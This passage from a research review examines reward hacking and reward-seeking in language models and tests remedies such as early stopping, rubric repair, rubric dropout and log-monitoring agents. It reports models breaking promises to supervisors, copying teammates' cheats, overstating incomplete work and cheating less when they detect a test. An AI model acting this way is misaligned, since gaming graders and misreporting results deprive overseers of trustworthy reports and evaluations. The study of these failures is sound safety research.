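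Transfer between checkable tasks can be much stronger. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) let agents see a record of their teammates' submissions, then gave them a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The agents picked this up from their context, without changing their weights. Both problems had an automated check, so the result does not extend directly to essays or medical advice.

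#### What the model believes about its grader

A model might carry a habit from one kind of task to another because it has learned a general aim of pleasing whatever grades it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because, when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that wants to do what its developers intend.

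The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders prefer some feature $f$ while the developer prefers its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the resulting measure as

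$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means the documents describe a grader that prefers $f$, $D_{\neg f}$ means they describe a developer who prefers the opposite, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model then shows $f$. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the developer.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

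| Version of the model | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The growth of the gap is more informative than any single rate. On the early version, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its usual level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training on coding-style choices, such as choosing between two equivalent ways to write a loop. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against the developer, the average gap changed comparatively little. So training increased the grader's influence in particular.

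A further experiment connects this to reward hacking, using a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its tests. On a harmless choice of coding style, this model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model that Redwood had trained the same way, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. Højmark and colleagues caution that reward hacking does not imply reward seeking, or the reverse. A model may have learned one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave well for as long as it thinks good behaviour will earn a high score.

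If reward-seeking is common, it would connect models' behaviour on checkable and uncheckable tasks. A reward-seeking model would aim for what looks correct when the grader is flawed, and nothing would tie its behaviour to the developer's wishes when it expects no grader. But this is only a prediction about fuzzy tasks, because the honesty tests involved an explicit promise or a false record, where an observer could easily identify a violation. Højmark and colleagues also think that a model may seek reward on tasks that resemble its training and rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation. The o3 versions they tested had no safety training, so the rates don't describe released models.

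#### Less cheating on checkable tasks

Late in 2026, several evaluations found that the newest models cheat less. OpenAI reports that in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The test covers agents that exploit a score and, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), agents that cross a boundary they should respect.

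Less cheating on these tests might mean that models have become more honest in general, or only that developers have trained away the kinds of cheating that tests can detect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence for the second possibility. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next-lowest rate. But Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. In some runs, its description of a solution differed materially from the code it had written.

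Part of the improvement may also come from the model recognising that it is being tested. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a low cheating rate on a benchmark is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work, especially work that nobody can check. The author ran these tests within a few days and calls them very tentative.

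Gray Swan's tracker could provide a rough test of whether the problems tend to occur together, because it also measures sycophancy. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy, close to its rate of cheating, but one model isn't enough to establish a relationship. Even a strong correlation across many models might only show that some developers are more careful in general.

#### Sloppy work where programs cannot check

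The most direct description of how models behave on uncheckable tasks is still informal. In an April 2026 post about overselling on hard-to-check tasks, Redwood Research reported that models often left out the trickier parts of an assignment and then listed everything they had done. When asked directly whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically answered that they had not. Redwood suggests that models have learned *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to make work look successful. It thinks this tendency comes from a collection of habits that scored well in training, more than from any single goal or deliberate plan.

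Using a second model as a reviewer did not fully solve the problem. In runs where the model cheated and overstated its results, it achieved less but looked better to the reviewer, so the reviewer's ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. The experiments with judges showed the same pattern during training, whereas here it appeared in the everyday use of finished models.

Redwood's evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one person's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually difficult tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. The post acknowledges that some of the failures may have been due to a lack of ability.

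There are also two possible explanations for why sloppy work is concentrated on hard-to-check tasks. A model may learn from exploitable coding tests that work only has to look good, and transfer this lesson to research and writing. Or graders of research and writing may reward polished but incomplete work, so that the model learns the habit directly on those tasks. Redwood mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks, which favours the second explanation. It adds that perfecting the rewards might not remove the tendency, because the structure of some training environments could still encourage it.

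The post gives about a 70% chance that the problems it describes will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but considers similar behaviour very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a program can't help. The comparison of Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 seven months later fits this forecast, since obvious cheating fell but overclaiming apparently did not.

A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same coding problems, one with sound tests and one with exploitable tests, and confirm that the second copy had learned to exploit them. Experts who did not know which copy was which would then compare the two copies' summaries, research plans or medical advice. If the second copy's work were more polished and less accurate, the coding tests would be the cause, because neither copy would have received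 new training on those tasks.

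## Remedies and how far they have been tested

A developer who finds that training rewards polished but faulty work can optimise less, improve the proxy, vary it during training, or watch the logs for exploits. Researchers have tested all four approaches, usually by checking whether a reference standard, such as a stronger judge, gives the resulting policy a higher score. If a developer tries ten remedies and keeps the one that the stronger judge rates highest, however, the developer is selecting for that judge's score, including its errors. The reference standard has then become a proxy too, and a high score from it alone does not establish that the chosen remedy works on the true objective.

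### Optimising less

If the reference score rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. Gao and colleagues found no sign that a KL penalty does better by steering the policy towards improvements that require little change. When they varied the penalty, the reference score at a given distance from the starting policy stayed the same. The penalty only made the score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. It did allow a higher proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between proxy and reference. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

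Their formula suggests that the stopping point doesn't have to be exact. With the coefficients used earlier for reinforcement learning ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$), the reference score peaks at 1.79, at about 20 nats. Stopping at 10 nats gives 1.71 and stopping at 40 gives 1.66, but continuing to 100 gives only 0.79. A developer therefore needs to know the best KL divergence only to within a factor of two, though even that estimate may take many reference measurements on a new task.

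#### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that needs no reference scores during training. It does need an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance that the policy moves, and $\|R_1\|$ is the largest such gain possible in any direction. Below this threshold, further training would lower at least one true reward within the bound.

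The walker should go north-east but earns money for going east. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so the threshold is about 0.71. Along a wall that runs 60 degrees south of east, each metre earns only 0.5, so the walker stops before losing any progress. But the rule depends only on the pay, so the walker would also stop at a wall running 60 degrees *north* of east, where each metre also earns 0.5 but would have brought 0.97 metres of progress.

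In the researchers' small simulated environments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only 19.3% of the experiments, so most runs didn't need it. If the bound on the angle is too small, the policy may do as badly as it would without the rule.

The researchers defined the true reward themselves in these tests, so they avoided the problem of a flawed reference standard. The problem returns when the rule is applied to a fuzzy task. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement to estimate the angle, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that judgement is.

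#### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for stopping that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable each answer is under the same policy, with and without the rubric in its instructions. The *self-internalisation gap* is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\right]$$

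where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $o$. If an answer averages −0.50 with the rubric and −0.62 without it, the gap is −0.12. A gap near zero means that the policy's ordinary answers have come to resemble those it writes with the rubric in front of it.

Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 training steps (four checkpoints) of the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop. The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peak is more useful. With the weak medical judge, the panel's score fell only from 0.38 to 0.36 over 200 steps, so an error of 100 steps would lower the score slightly.

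The more serious limitation is that the panel used the same rubrics, so the gap can show when a policy stops getting better at satisfying a rubric but not what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have trained to the end. That run produced the policy whose answers lost to the untrained model's on 78.4% of questions when the same panel judged without a rubric.

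### Improving the proxy

#### Several reward models

Stopping early only limits the damage from a poor proxy. One of the first attempts at a better proxy was to train several reward models and combine their scores, for instance by taking the lowest, so that an answer that exploits a quirk of one model scores low. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles help, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

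Adding more models can't solve the problem if they share errors. Kohli's nine judge models were worth only about two independent votes, and a thousand equally correlated models would be worth fewer than three.

Later methods average the weights of several reward models into one or separate out the part of the score that depends on length. Yang and colleagues object in *Rubric Dropout* that all these methods need extra reward models.

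#### Fresh feedback

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers it learned from. Developers can therefore pause, collect comparisons of the policy's current answers, and train a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues predict the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If $k$ rounds together cover a distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence), each round covers $d/k$, and the total is

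$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the gain from fresh feedback. With the same coefficients as before, four rounds would raise the score at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3.

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, it implies that $k$ rounds can reach $k$ times the peak of a single round, however large $k$ is. Gao and colleagues accept that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. In the experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, fresh comparisons only reduced the decline. New comparisons from the same raters will contain the same systematic errors.

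Fresh data can even make a good checker worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a checker for one requirement, $F$, of a task that also has other requirements. A developer tests it on the policy's latest answers by the chance that it scores a random successful answer above a random failed one, so 0.5 is guessing. This test score is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

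where $q$ is the share of failed answers that already satisfy $F$. $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the checker separates successes from answers that violate $F$, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ how well it separates them from answers that fail for another reason. A perfect checker for $F$ has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$, so its test score is $1 - q/2$. As the policy learns to satisfy $F$, $q$ approaches 1 and the perfect checker's score falls towards guessing.

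In a test on school mathematics, $F$ was the requirement to box the final answer. Training raised the success rate from 30% to 65%, while the checker's test score fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker could still separate successes from unboxed answers almost perfectly (0.995). A developer who saw only the test score might retrain the checker on fresh answers, nearly all of which would be boxed. In a study of heart recordings, retraining a checker on whether the whole task had succeeded made it worse at its own check in every paired comparison. Keeping examples of the old failures in the data prevented this.

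Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any developer runs exactly this procedure, but their result shows how a sensible-looking standard can favour the wrong remedy. When $q$ is high enough, a checker that is worse at $F$ but picks up some information about the other requirements gets the better test score.

#### Stronger judges

The stronger judge in the medical and science experiments greatly reduced exploitation, partly because it gave undeserved credit less often. Using the panel's verdict as the reference, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak judge wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria on science answers written before training, and the strong judge 5.5%. But the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of overall comparisons with the untrained model when the judges had no rubric.

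The researchers chose the strong judge for its agreement with the panel, then used the same panel to show that training with this judge produced a better policy. The judge's advantage could therefore come partly from sharing the panel's errors. HealthBench is a useful check because it wasn't used to choose the judge and physicians wrote its rubrics. The medical policy trained with the strong judge also did better on HealthBench.

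#### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for faults that a rubric doesn't mention before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, a rubric that requires only the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris and places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

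Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing bad answers. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement did not come simply from adding criteria.

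Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies with rubrics for 2,000 questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. They call this "indirect evidence" that the method reduces reward hacking, which seems right. The comparisons cover only finished policies, so they can't show whether the repair delayed or reduced a decline during training. The final judge was GPT-4.1 and the model that applied the rubrics was the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so the two may make the same errors. If the judge that confirms defects makes an error, that error can also end up in the rubric.

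### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step, so *Rubric Dropout*, by a different Yang and colleagues, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because the training algorithm compares them with one another. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

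Suppose one answer beats its rivals by meeting a single criterion worth ten points, and another by meeting ten criteria worth one point each. If dropout removes each criterion with a probability of one half, both answers keep an average lead of five points. But the first answer's lead is either ten points or zero, while the second's is usually between three and seven. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick much less reliable than the reward for a broadly good answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

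The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Task and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
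| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The largest science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points more than the dropout run averaged late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training.

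The medical gains may be mostly luck. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. For the largest medical policy, they tried five dropout rates from 20% to 60%. The best rate gained 2.0 points, but the average gain over all five was 0.7. Picking the best rate by the stronger judge's score and then reporting that same score overstates the benefit, an example of regressional Goodhart. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy are harder to attribute to luck, but they also need repeating.

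Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similarly worded criteria as a group. If three criteria repeat one requirement, independent 50% dropout removes all three an eighth of the time, while block dropout removes them half the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six settings. However, the 2.8-point gap comes from a comparison with the weaker of two independent dropout runs, and the stronger one beat both block dropout runs.

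### Watching the training logs

In the CHERRL experiments with planted biases, Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs to find when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesises what has changed, measures how often the change appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

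The agent's best version detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them for the slowly spreading format bias. General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in every run but dated it less accurately, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in half of the runs. Searching one log cost about five cents.

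The agent worked on finished logs, so the experiment does not show how early it would have raised an alarm during training. All six runs contained hacking, so they can't show how often it would raise a false alarm. The agent was less reliable at diagnosing the hacking than at dating it. In the medical run, for example, it noticed the rewarded phrase but attributed the lexical bias to longer answers. The planted features were also easy to see in the text, whereas a policy that gradually wrote more false medical claims might leave no such visible sign.

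### Whether a remedy works on the true objective

The best reply to the question about reference standards is that choosing among remedies applies little optimisation pressure. Choosing the best of seven is a form of best-of-n selection, which by the usual formula applies only about 1.1 nats. Nats of selection among remedies are not strictly comparable with nats of training, but a few choices clearly leave much less room to exploit a judge's errors than thousands of training steps do. Such a choice mostly selects for luck, which researchers can remove by repeating the chosen remedy with new random seeds and prompts.

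This reply is weaker for a whole field than for one team. If many teams publish only the remedies that improved the same benchmark, the selection pressure adds up, and keeping the best of a thousand variants already applies 5.9 nats. The reply also fails if the reference standard shares a bias with the proxy, because that bias can mislead without any selection. If both score long answers higher, for example, a remedy that happens to lengthen answers will look good the first time anyone tries it.

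Researchers need a final test that wasn't used to design or choose the remedy and that is likely to have different flaws. Tasks with an exact answer are a good place to start. For example, researchers could try an ensemble of judges on Egashira's decimal sums, where the checker has a planted flaw but the true reward is known. A remedy that fails there probably doesn't deserve an expensive trial, but success wouldn't show that it works against other kinds of flaw or on fuzzy tasks.

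The next step for Rubric Dropout would be to have physicians blindly compare answers from late in training, from policies trained with and without it. The researchers should write down their prediction first and run the test once. If they then use the result to choose a better dropout rate, the new rate needs a fresh test, because the physicians' verdicts helped select it.

Even this would not detect an error that the physicians share with both judges. No experiment can rule out a shared error, but each additional standard with different faults makes one less likely to explain a good result. The tests of rubric repair, Rubric Dropout and the self-internalisation gap all used language models to judge the trained policies' answers, so they have not ruled out even the errors that language models have in common.
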